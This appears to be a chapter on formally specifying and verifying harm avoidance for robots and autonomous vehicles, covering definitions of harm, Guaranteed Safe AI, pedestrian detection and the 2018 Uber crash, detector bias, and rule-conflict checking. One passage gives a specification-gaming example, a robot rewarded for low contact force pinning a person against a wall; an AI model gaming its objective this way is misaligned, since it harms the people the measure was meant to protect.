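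Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of the people it kills would have recovered untreated. It also saves 40% who would otherwise have died, against 30% for treatment 1, so the net gain is 30 percentage points either way. A program that maximises expected utility therefore scores the two treatments equally. To separate them, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from utility, giving U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the program should avoid it.

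"Counterfactual Harm" applies its definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to clinical trial data. Harm was measured against a default dose of zero. Maximising the expected improvement gave a dose of 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ, the weight on expected harm, to 100 reduced it to 17.3 mg. Near the optimum, small gains in effectiveness brought large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect. These results were calculated from the model and have not been tested in a trial with patients.

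Richens and colleagues also considered objectives that are expected values calculated only from the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They proved that, under mild conditions, every such objective will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the program learns the new environment perfectly. A weighted sum of violation scores is such an objective when the scores depend only on what happened. The change may be unlikely, but the theorem implies that no score of this type can avoid needless harm in every environment.

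Data alone cannot determine the probability in the formula. In a trial, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients might survive. Anyone harmed by the treatment must be among the 20% who die after receiving it, but nobody can observe whether those patients would have survived without it, so the harmed share could be anything from 0 to 20%. Treatments 1 and 2 would produce identical survival figures, so telling them apart requires a causal model of how each one works.

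A similar limit applies to auditing an AI system by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered a system that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the settings where observers have seen it act. They proved that observers can use its behaviour to bound how much harm its internal model attributes to a decision, but generally cannot determine the exact amount.

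Suppose utility is 1 if the worker is unhurt, 0.5 if the worker's leg is broken and 0 if the worker dies, and the default is that the cart stands still. If the cart had stood still, the forklift would have broken the worker's leg. By this formula, the harm is max{0, 0.5 − 0.5} = 0, so the cart did no harm. A specification that used the formula would let the cart hit anyone whom another vehicle was about to injure just as badly.

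Richens and colleagues recognise this problem, which philosophers call pre-emption, and offer a second version of the formula that follows only chosen causal paths. To find the direct harm, the verifier computes what would have happened if the cart had stood still and the forklift had still missed the worker, as it actually did. The worker would have been unhurt, so the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their examples show that neither version is right everywhere. In one, a thief takes one dollar from a man, which stops a second thief from taking two. In another, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet they judge the first by direct harm and the second by total harm. Someone therefore has to choose in advance which version a controller should use in each situation.

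### Causes, contrasts and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, first ask what caused the injury. The simplest test of causation, whether the injury would have happened but for the action, fails in the accident for the reason just given. They use a more refined test by Halpern, which lets the verifier hold some events as they actually were while changing the action.

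Their test is contrastive, meaning that it compares one action with an alternative and one outcome with another. An action a, rather than a′, harms a person when:

- the actual outcome is worse than a default utility d
- choosing a rather than a′ caused that outcome rather than a better one

To apply the definition to the cart, the model needs separate variables for "the cart hits the worker" and "the forklift hits the worker". The second is true only if the forklift is coming and the cart has not already hit the worker. The forklift did not actually hit the worker. If we hold that fact fixed and change the cart's action to standing still, the worker is unhurt. Driving rather than standing still therefore caused a broken leg rather than no injury. If d is 1, the utility of being unhurt, the cart harmed the worker.

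The same paper defines strict harm by adding a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have led to a worse outcome. The cart also strictly harmed the worker, because the leg would have broken either way. If the forklift would have killed the worker, the cart caused harm but not strict harm, and its manufacturer could argue that the collision was justified.

| Definition | Forklift would have broken the same leg | Forklift would have killed the worker |
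|---|---|---|
| Energy, distance or force limit | Violation | Violation |
| Protected condition "worker is unhurt" | Violation | Violation |
| Counterfactual account, total harm | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual account, direct harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal account, harm | Yes | Yes |
| Causal account, strict harm | Yes | No |

Strict harm depends on which alternatives the model contains. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. Its design gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but it will crash in 8, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative in the model is to carry on, which would have injured Bob more severely, the car did not strictly harm him. Bob says that he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right about his driving,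 the car did strictly harm him. A manufacturer could therefore get a favourable verdict by leaving an option out of the model.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extends the account with a numerical measure of harm. If an action caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm is max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}, and the verifier takes the largest value over all the alternatives. For the cart this is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. Because of the minimum, failing to provide something better than the default adds no harm.

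Their figures for the two treatments differ from those of Richens and colleagues. With recovery as the default, treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, assuming the treatments' effects are independent. If treatment 2 were not an option, treatment 1 would harm nobody. Adding an option can therefore make an unchanged action harmful. This may be reasonable for a doctor choosing between drugs, but it means that a robot's harm score depends on the alternatives its planner considers.

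Decisions that involve uncertainty or many people require combining these scores. Beckers and colleagues propose weighting the probabilities, because they argue that people often don't judge by simply adding up expected harm. In their example, driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving 20% slower halves it. With death valued at minus a million and slow arrival at 0.9, expected utility favours the slower car. Most people prefer the faster one, and the weighting can reproduce this preference by treating the tiny probability as zero. This is plausible as a description of human choices, but a safety verifier that treated the probability as zero would report no fatal harm from a fleet that kills someone every million trips on average.

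A definition of harm can include a penalty for when a policy's harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group. Someone must list the groups beforehand and decide how large a difference counts as disproportionate.

### Harm by omission

Now suppose the cart is parked beside the aisle and could block the forklift's path, but it stays where it is and the forklift breaks the worker's leg. Asimov's inaction clause makes this a violation, but Richens and colleagues point out that "allow to come to harm" might mean harming by inaction or merely failing to help.

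Under their formula, the harm depends on the default action. If the default is to stay parked, the cart has done what the default requires and the harm is zero. If the default is to block the forklift, the harm is 0.5. They suggest choosing the default according to the agent's duties. For example, Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop assistant harms him by withholding clubs he has paid for. A delivery cart might therefore have "stay parked" as its default, while a robot installed to guard the aisle would have "block the forklift".

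Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can miss real harm. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, prescribing the drug seems to be the natural default, so the measured harm would be zero. Richens and colleagues would choose "no treatment" as the default in that case, because the question concerns the drug's own effect. But if no treatment is always the default, a doctor who treats nobody is counted as doing no harm, whereas under the causal account, on the assumptions that gave 16% and 20%, withholding both treatments would harm 46% of patients.

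A default utility has its own difficulty with omissions. It sets the level of wellbeing a person can expect, so a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are normal, but not in most of Europe. But it doesn't specify who owes the person that level. In the aisle, the worker's leg is broken whether the cart drives into the worker or stays parked and lets the forklift do so. Either way, the cart has caused harm if the default is 1 and has not if the default is 0.5. The default may vary with the context, but the context covers only what is settled before the cart acts, so the default is the same for both choices. Designers who want to rank hitting a worker as worse than failing to rescue one should write a separate rule for each.

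Richens and colleagues found a further problem, using the example of a drowning soldier. An officer decides not to attempt a rescue, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. Under the causal account, the verifier can hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm. Most people would say that the officer could not have saved the soldier. The technique correctly attributes the collision to the cart but wrongly attributes harm to the officer, because it lets the verifier hold an event fixed even when the alternative action would have changed it.

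### What the verifier has to supply

Each step away from physical measurement requires more information from outside the controller.

| Definition | Model | Judgement of value | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Sensor readings, or a model of motion and contact | None beyond the choice of limit | A fixed limit |
| Protected conditions | The effects of each action | A list of conditions | The state at the start |
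| Counterfactual account | A causal model with probabilities | A utility for each outcome | A default action, and sometimes a choice of causal paths |
| Causal account | A causal model with intermediate events and alternative actions | A utility for each outcome | A default utility |

All four also assume that the software knows who can be harmed.

The causal account also takes a lot of computation, because a verifier may have to try every set of events that it could hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, with a running time likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect practical models to be small enough for an exhaustive search, and the problem becomes much easier if the simple but-for test suffices. Their expectation is plausible for an accident investigation with a dozen variables and a week to run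 the search. Physical limits are better for a planner that compares hundreds of trajectories every second, and engineers can use the causal definition offline to test whether those limits prevent the harms that matter.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general three-part framework for checking AI systems against specifications, including harm specifications. A world model gives, for every state and action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. A safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. A verifier computes that number or proves a bound on it. For the warehouse, the number might be the probability that a cart completes a shift without harming anyone, and the verifier might prove that it is at least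 0.9999 under every distribution the world model allows.

The framework accepts both narrow and broad specifications. Its example for driverless cars uses a rulebook as the specification, with a smaller set of safety rules for a backup system that takes over outside the expected conditions. Engineers already write limited specifications, such as collision avoidance, by hand. A household robot that must ensure "no harm" needs a much broader specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from the causal definition of harm, but they admit that putting such a definition into a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Halpern is an author of both the framework and the definition.

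The appendix that presents the definition simplifies causation to the but-for test, leaving out the step of holding other events fixed. Under that wording, the cart did not cause the injury, and so did no harm, because the worker's leg would have been injured even if the cart had stood still. A verifier that implemented the appendix literally could certify a cart that runs into people whom a forklift is about to hit.

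The most common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This reasoning is sound, but it requires a very small ε. A cart that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a 99% guarantee for that hour needs ε below about one in 3.6 million. Evidence that ε is this small has to come from observation, because the proof assumes its value.

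Their second reply is that an AI system that can carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument concerns deliberate plans by powerful systems and is little help with a simple cart that injures someone by accident. The strongest of their three replies is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A company that has driven a million miles without a crash also assumes that future roads will resemble past ones. When an assumption is written down, a regulator can examine it and a monitor can check whether it still holds.

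People are especially hard to model. The verifier can require safety for every behaviour in a permitted set, such as walking in any direction at up to 2 m/s, instead of predicting what a worker will do. This requirement may stop the cart from entering any aisle where somebody is working, and the proof does not cover a worker who runs.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about symbols cannot give strong guarantees about physical systems, partly because nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even with a perfect theory of physics, one could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data, with cautious allowances for error, which makes the guarantee conditional.

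The specification may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop tracking it once a system optimises against it. For instance, a robot rewarded for low contact force might pin a person gently against a wall for an hour. They respond that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal, that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole vehicle than for each component, and that AI systems can help to propose and criticise specifications. None of these answers provides a default utility or a rule for which omissions count as harm.

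By late 2026, some parts of the proposal had advanced more than others. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named the specialist labour of writing proofs as a major obstacle and expected AI to take over much of it. That expectation now looks sound, because AI systems write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. The case for explicit world models has also gained some support. Bellot and colleagues cite the proposal and argue that their results on the limits of what behaviour can reveal help to justify it. Progress on defining harm has been slower. In a 2026 revision of their quantitative paper, Beckers and colleagues still describe their work as a first step and call for empirical and philosophical studies of how people set the default.

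## Defining and detecting a person

A rule against harming people protects someone only if the specification counts them as a person and the machine's sensors detect them. A specification might leave out a forklift driver, or a camera might miss a worker whom the specification includes. Engineers have to fix the definition and the detection separately, because improving one does not correct errors in the other.

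### Who counts as a person

Lawyers use "person" for anything that can hold rights and duties. US federal statutes normally count companies as persons, and New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River one in 2017. A cart that protected persons in this sense would have to weigh a company's losses against an injury to a worker's leg.

Philosophers have often reserved the word "person" for beings with certain mental abilities. John Locke, writing in the 1690s, defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself the same being at different times and places. A newborn probably doesn't meet this definition. A safety rule must protect newborns too, so it needs a definition closer to "living human being".

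Even that phrase has borderline cases. A hospital delivery robot may share a lift with a patient whose brain has died but whose heart is still beating, and people disagree about whether such a patient is alive. They disagree even more about the status of a fetus, but a robot that keeps clear of a pregnant woman protects the fetus either way.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that no definition can rule out such cases completely. He imagined a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a span (about 23 centimetres) tall. The ordinary rules for using the word "man" do not settle whether this being is a man, because nobody had such a case in mind. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Near" is vague, and an engineer can make it precise by writing "within two metres". But however carefully the engineer defines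 "person", a case may arise that the engineer did not foresee.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same problem in statutes in a 1958 essay. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. A judge can decide such cases after the event and consider what the ban was for, but a controller's predicate must come out true or false for every object in view, many times a second. The people who chose the classes and labelled the training images have therefore already settled the doubtful cases, perhaps without noticing.

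### Narrower classes

Engineers mostly avoid "person" and write their specifications with narrower classes that sensors can handle.

| Class | Typical use | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable road user | Road vehicles | People inside cars and, on some definitions, motorcyclists |
| Human within the work cell | Industrial robots | Anyone outside the cell, even if the robot could throw a part at them |
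| Pedestrian, as a detector's label | Cameras and laser scanners | Cyclists, drivers, and anyone unlike the people in the training images |
| Obstacle | Simple stop zones | Nobody the sensor can see, but people get no more room than pallets |

The same term can also cover different people in different places. A 2019 EU regulation counts riders of powered two-wheelers as vulnerable road users, while 2022 guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration excludes motorcyclists. A proof that a car protects "vulnerable road users" might therefore cover motorcyclists in one market but not the other, even though the software is the same.

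These omissions matter more when the rules have a strict order. Suppose the top rule protects vulnerable road users and a lower rule covers collisions with vehicles. If an autonomous car could only brush a cyclist's elbow or drive into an occupied car, it would have to hit the occupied car. A designer can prevent this by basing the top rule on human injury and treating every moving car as occupied.

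In a robot work cell, the sensors usually detect entry rather than people. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, stops the robot when anything interrupts it. If a worker walks through and stands inside, the beams are clear again, so the designer also needs a second sensor or a restart button that nobody can reach from inside the cell.

### What the controller believes

Suppose the specification has the right class. The cart's rule against moving near a person can be written as

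□(near → ¬moving)

But a proof about the decision layer covers only the controller's beliefs, as with the robot that searched rubble for survivors. If B(near) means that the controller believes a person is near, model checking can prove

□(B(near) → ¬moving)

To get from this result to the rule about people, a verifier needs a third statement:

□(near → B(near))

Whether the cart always detects a nearby person depends on its cameras, the lighting, the person's clothing and a neural network. The proved property constrains the cart only when it detects someone nearby, so a cart with tape over its camera still satisfies it.

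Some proofs assume that the robot knows where people are. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verifies the choices a simulated robot makes based on its beliefs about people walking towards a hole. Those beliefs come from a simulated environment that holds everyone's true position, so the result does not account for sensor error.

The opposite error, detecting a person when nobody is near, does not endanger anyone in the aisle, but it can violate a liveness property, because a cart that misclassifies a coat on a hook as a worker may never set off. If engineers make the detector less sensitive to prevent this, it will miss more people.

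### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The following timeline of what the software recorded comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

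| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
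| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated objects classified as "other" as static and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if the label stayed the same for long enough.

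At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay meant to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The recorded figures suggest that the vehicle could have started braking much later than the first detection and still stopped in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres away. Stopping from its speed at that point takes about 42 metres within the software's braking limits, ignoring processing delay.

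According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at a phone instead of the road, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

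The car did not break the rule "brake for any pedestrian in your path" as its software evaluated it, because the predicate "pedestrian in path" was false in every recorded state. This is worrying for a verifier because a proof of that rule over the software's internal state would have held throughout the crash, and a monitor using the same state would have reported no violation.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake even when braking can only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Locating people remained a problem elsewhere in the industry. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

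A woman pushing a bicycle fits two of the software's classes, and forcing a choice between them loses information. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a version that keeps the sets for an object's type, location and action consistent with one another. A rule could then protect anything whose set includes "pedestrian", though the machine would stop more often for things that are not people. The probability is an average over cases like those in the calibration data, so it is not guaranteed for each kind of person separately.

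### Whom the detectors miss

Average figures can hide large differences between groups. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators labelled the people in the images by age and gender, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. The study counted a person as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the person's true box by more than half.

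The first version of the study reported that the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. Li and colleagues later revised the study under the title *Bias Behind the Wheel*, which still reported the age gap but not the skin-tone gap.

| Group | Average miss rate, revised version |
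|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% |
| Children | 43.89% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.15% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.71% |

The difference of 0.44 points between light and dark skin is not statistically significant. Only three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. The original title therefore no longer describes the results, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a later study of eight detectors, still states in its introduction that detectors miss people with darker skin more often.

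The evidence on age is much stronger. Children had a significantly higher miss rate than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. At night the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults. Women and men had almost equal rates by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* examines this explanation by comparing pedestrians of similar height in the image. If size is the whole explanation, a child close to the car is easier to detect than these averages imply.

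These figures come from research models working on single images, without the laser scanners, radar and tracking that a vehicle may add, so they are not the miss rates of cars on sale. They also cover only people who should have been fairly easy to see, because the study left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden.

Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so pooling everyone gives a miss rate of about 24.3%, which is barely above the adult rate and almost 20 percentage points below the rate for children. A proof based on the pooled rate would be roughly right for adults but would greatly understate how often the detector misses children.

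### Putting the detector into the proof

The analysis usually starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector reports each class when the true class is known. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses such a table to build a Markov chain, a model in which each move between states has a fixed probability. Each move's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the reports that would make the controller choose it.

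In one example, a car must stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian is there. In an illustrative confusion matrix, the detector reports the pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as some other object twice, and as an empty pavement three times. Either of the first two reports slows the car, so it slows with probability 12/15. To stop in time, a car that starts at speed 10 must slow in nine successive steps and then get a correct report in the tenth, which has probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. A model checker does the same calculation for Markov chains with far more states. The detector's errors differ in their consequences, because mistaking the pedestrian for another object, such as a bin, still slows the car and so helps it to stop.

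Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They replaced the camera and the neural network with probabilities measured on 11,108 images. For example, the network reported the heading correctly in 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, so the model used a probability of 0.675 for a correct report in that case. The model checker could then compute how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway. This makes a large network manageable, but the researchers had to assume that the test images were independent samples of what the camera would see in service.

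A confusion matrix can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify two reasons: the measured rates come from a limited number of images, and one state of the model may cover a range of distances over which the true rate varies. They replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both sources of error, and the model checker assumes the worst values within the intervals. They prove that the resulting safety estimate is conservative with high probability, and test the method on emergency braking in simulation.

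The intervals still describe the detector's behaviour only in the conditions where the data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for a new environment, such as a warehouse with different lighting. It uses new data to estimate the probability that the detector's behaviour there still falls within the intervals. The guarantee then combines a confidence with a probability, for example 95% confidence that the cart completes its trip safely with probability at least 0.99. If the lighting has changed the detector's behaviour, the confidence falls, and the operator can see that the old proof may no longer apply.

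A verifier can avoid probabilities by using a perception contract, which bounds the detector's error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a set of permitted outputs for each true state, subject to two conditions. The detector's output must always lie in the set, at least in a stated range of environments, and the machine must stay safe whichever permitted output it receives. For the cart, a contract might require the reported distance to a person to be within 0.3 metres of the true distance. A cart that keeps every reported distance above 2.3 metres then stays at least 2 metres away.

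Contracts can also be inverted to map the detector's output to a set of possible true states. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned such a contract from data and used it to land a small drone. The drone landed safely on its pad, while a controller without the contract failed. The set contains the true state only with high probability, so the proof again depends on measured data.

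A bound on distance error does not help when the detector misses a person completely, because there is no reported distance to correct. The contract must therefore also limit how long a miss can last. For example, it might require the detector to find a nearby person in at least one of any five consecutive frames.

### Five frames at a 10% miss rate

Suppose the cart's camera takes ten frames a second and its detector misses a person in 10% of frames. A worker steps into the aisle, and the cart can stop in time if it detects the worker in any of the next five frames.

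If the errors are independent, the probability of missing a person in all five frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But frames a tenth of a second apart are often almost identical, so one miss makes another more likely. Suppose that 80% of misses are followed by another miss and the overall miss rate is still 10%. The probability of missing the person in all five is then 0.1 × 0.8⁴ = 0.041, or about 1 in 24. In the extreme case, the detector misses one worker in ten in every frame, perhaps because of their clothing, and always detects the others.

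| Pattern of errors | Misses 5 frames in a row | Misses 10 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 80% of misses followed by another | 1 in 24 | 1 in 75 |
| Never recognises one worker in ten | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

All three detectors have the same miss rate, so a confusion matrix does not distinguish them. If a fleet had 1,000 such encounters a day, the independent detector would fail to detect a worker in time about once every 100 days, and the 80% detector about 41 times a day.

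The cause of the error determines which pattern is realistic. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, contrasts errors caused by rain with errors caused by the reflectance of an oncoming car. Rain can disturb each measurement separately, while the car's surface stays the same from one frame to the next. In the simulated driving tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

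Software that tracks objects across frames can bridge only short gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At a 10% miss rate, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 1 in 100 trillion if the misses are independent, which would justify ignoring the hazard. If 80% of misses are followed by another, the probability is about 1 in 180.

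A verifier can represent this kind of memory by adding a predicate such as "missed in the last frame" to the model's state, or by adding the lasting cause of the misses. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error rates for different operating conditions, but assumes that these rates depend only on the current condition and state. That assumption fails if dark overalls make a worker hard to see and the model has no variable for overalls.

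The extra probabilities have to be measured separately for each group, and on video, because the length of a miss can't be measured from unrelated still images. If errors were independent, the average detector in Li and colleagues' study would miss an adult in three successive frames 1.3% of the time and a child 8.5% of the time. The ratio between the two miss rates would grow from less than two for a single frame to more than six for three. The true figure for children may well be higher, because a child remains small from one frame to the next.

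## Checking the rules for conflicts and gaps

No controller can obey two rules that require opposite actions, even if every predicate has a clear definition and a reliable detector. The rules can also permit something their writers meant to forbid, and proving that the software follows them will not reveal this gap. Engineers therefore look for conflicts and gaps before verifying the software. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes precise, consistent and complete requirements as a prerequisite for verification.

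Much of the recent work on this step uses SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced them in 2022 as a way for lawyers, ethicists and other experts to write rules for robots. In their main example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, it should refuse and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

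A small formal language gives such sentences a fixed form, "when trigger then response", followed by any number of "unless" clauses. Triggers and responses are events, such as an alarm or a phone call. Conditions refer to measures, which are values the robot can read at any moment, such as whether the user consents. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give rules for a robot that assists someone at home. Two of them, in plain words, are:

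- when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes
- when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case make no such call for the next 4 minutes

The exception clause puts the user's wishes above the duty to call for help. Unlike the rules in a rulebook, SLEEC rules have no violation scores, so if two of them conflict, the controller has no permitted action and no guidance on which rule to break.

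### Five faults

LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool developed at the University of Toronto, looks for five kinds of fault. The examples here are for the warehouse cart.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | The rule's trigger always leads to a violation | "When BatteryLow then Stop" and "when BatteryLow then not Stop within 10 minutes" |
| Situational conflict | The trigger makes a violation unavoidable in some situations | "When OrderReceived then SetOff within 1 minute" and "when PersonNear then not SetOff within 5 minutes", if an order arrives a minute after the person |
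| Redundancy | Removing the rule would permit nothing new | "When DoorOpens then FlashLights", if other rules are "when DoorOpens then Stop" and "when Stop then FlashLights" |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent the machine from doing its job | "When ShiftStarts then not SetOff within 8 hours" |
| Insufficiency | The machine can obey every rule and still do something its designers want to prevent | "When PersonAhead then Stop" is the only rule about people, so the cart may reverse into someone |

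Such faults are common in rules that people write by hand. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 faults in 233 rules written by eight people from several professions. In a 2024 experiment, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia and checked them without the tool. The analysis still found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies.

LEGOS-SLEEC uses satisfiability checking, which either finds a run that meets a list of logical conditions or reports that none exists. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) introduced this use of the method. A rule is redundant if no run breaks it while obeying all the others. A rule has a vacuous conflict if there is no run in which its trigger occurs and every rule holds. The rules are insufficient if the tool finds a run that obeys all of them but contains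 the unwanted behaviour.

The tool can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs a list of the machine's purposes and a list of behaviours to prevent. It will not report the reversing cart unless somebody has already thought of that danger, so the rules may be incomplete even when the tool reports no faults.

The search can also be slow. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, prove that even without deadlines, deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so the worst-case running time probably grows exponentially. But published sets are small. The 233 rules cover nine systems, with 15 to 39 rules each.

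Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, recommend fixing conflicts first because they can hide other faults. With the two battery rules in the table, no run in which the battery gets low can obey every rule. A search for dangerous behaviour on a low battery therefore finds nothing, even if the rules have a serious gap there. Any other rule with the same trigger also looks redundant, so an engineer might delete it.

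### Checking rules in pairs

The second method translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation that describes a system as processes taking part in events. One event, called "tock", marks the passing of each unit of time. A model checker then examines the rules two at a time for conflicts and redundancies.

Calinescu and colleagues use this method to find a conflict between the home robot's two rules. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the alarm rule requires a call within three minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids one until four minutes after it. The researchers suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time for the call when the fall comes first. The rules can still conflict when the alarm comes first. If the robot has not called by 90 seconds after the alarm, and the user then falls and refuses help, the robot may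 not call until 150 seconds, but its deadline is 120. Calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this conflict, though neither rule requires that.

Checking rules in pairs misses faults that involve three or more rules. The cart's rule about flashing its lights when a door opens is redundant only because of the other two rules together, so comparing it with either one alone would miss the redundancy. Satisfiability checking would find it because it examines the whole set. The process algebra has the advantage of representing the order and timing of the robot's reactions, and engineers can later check a model of the robot's design against the same translation.

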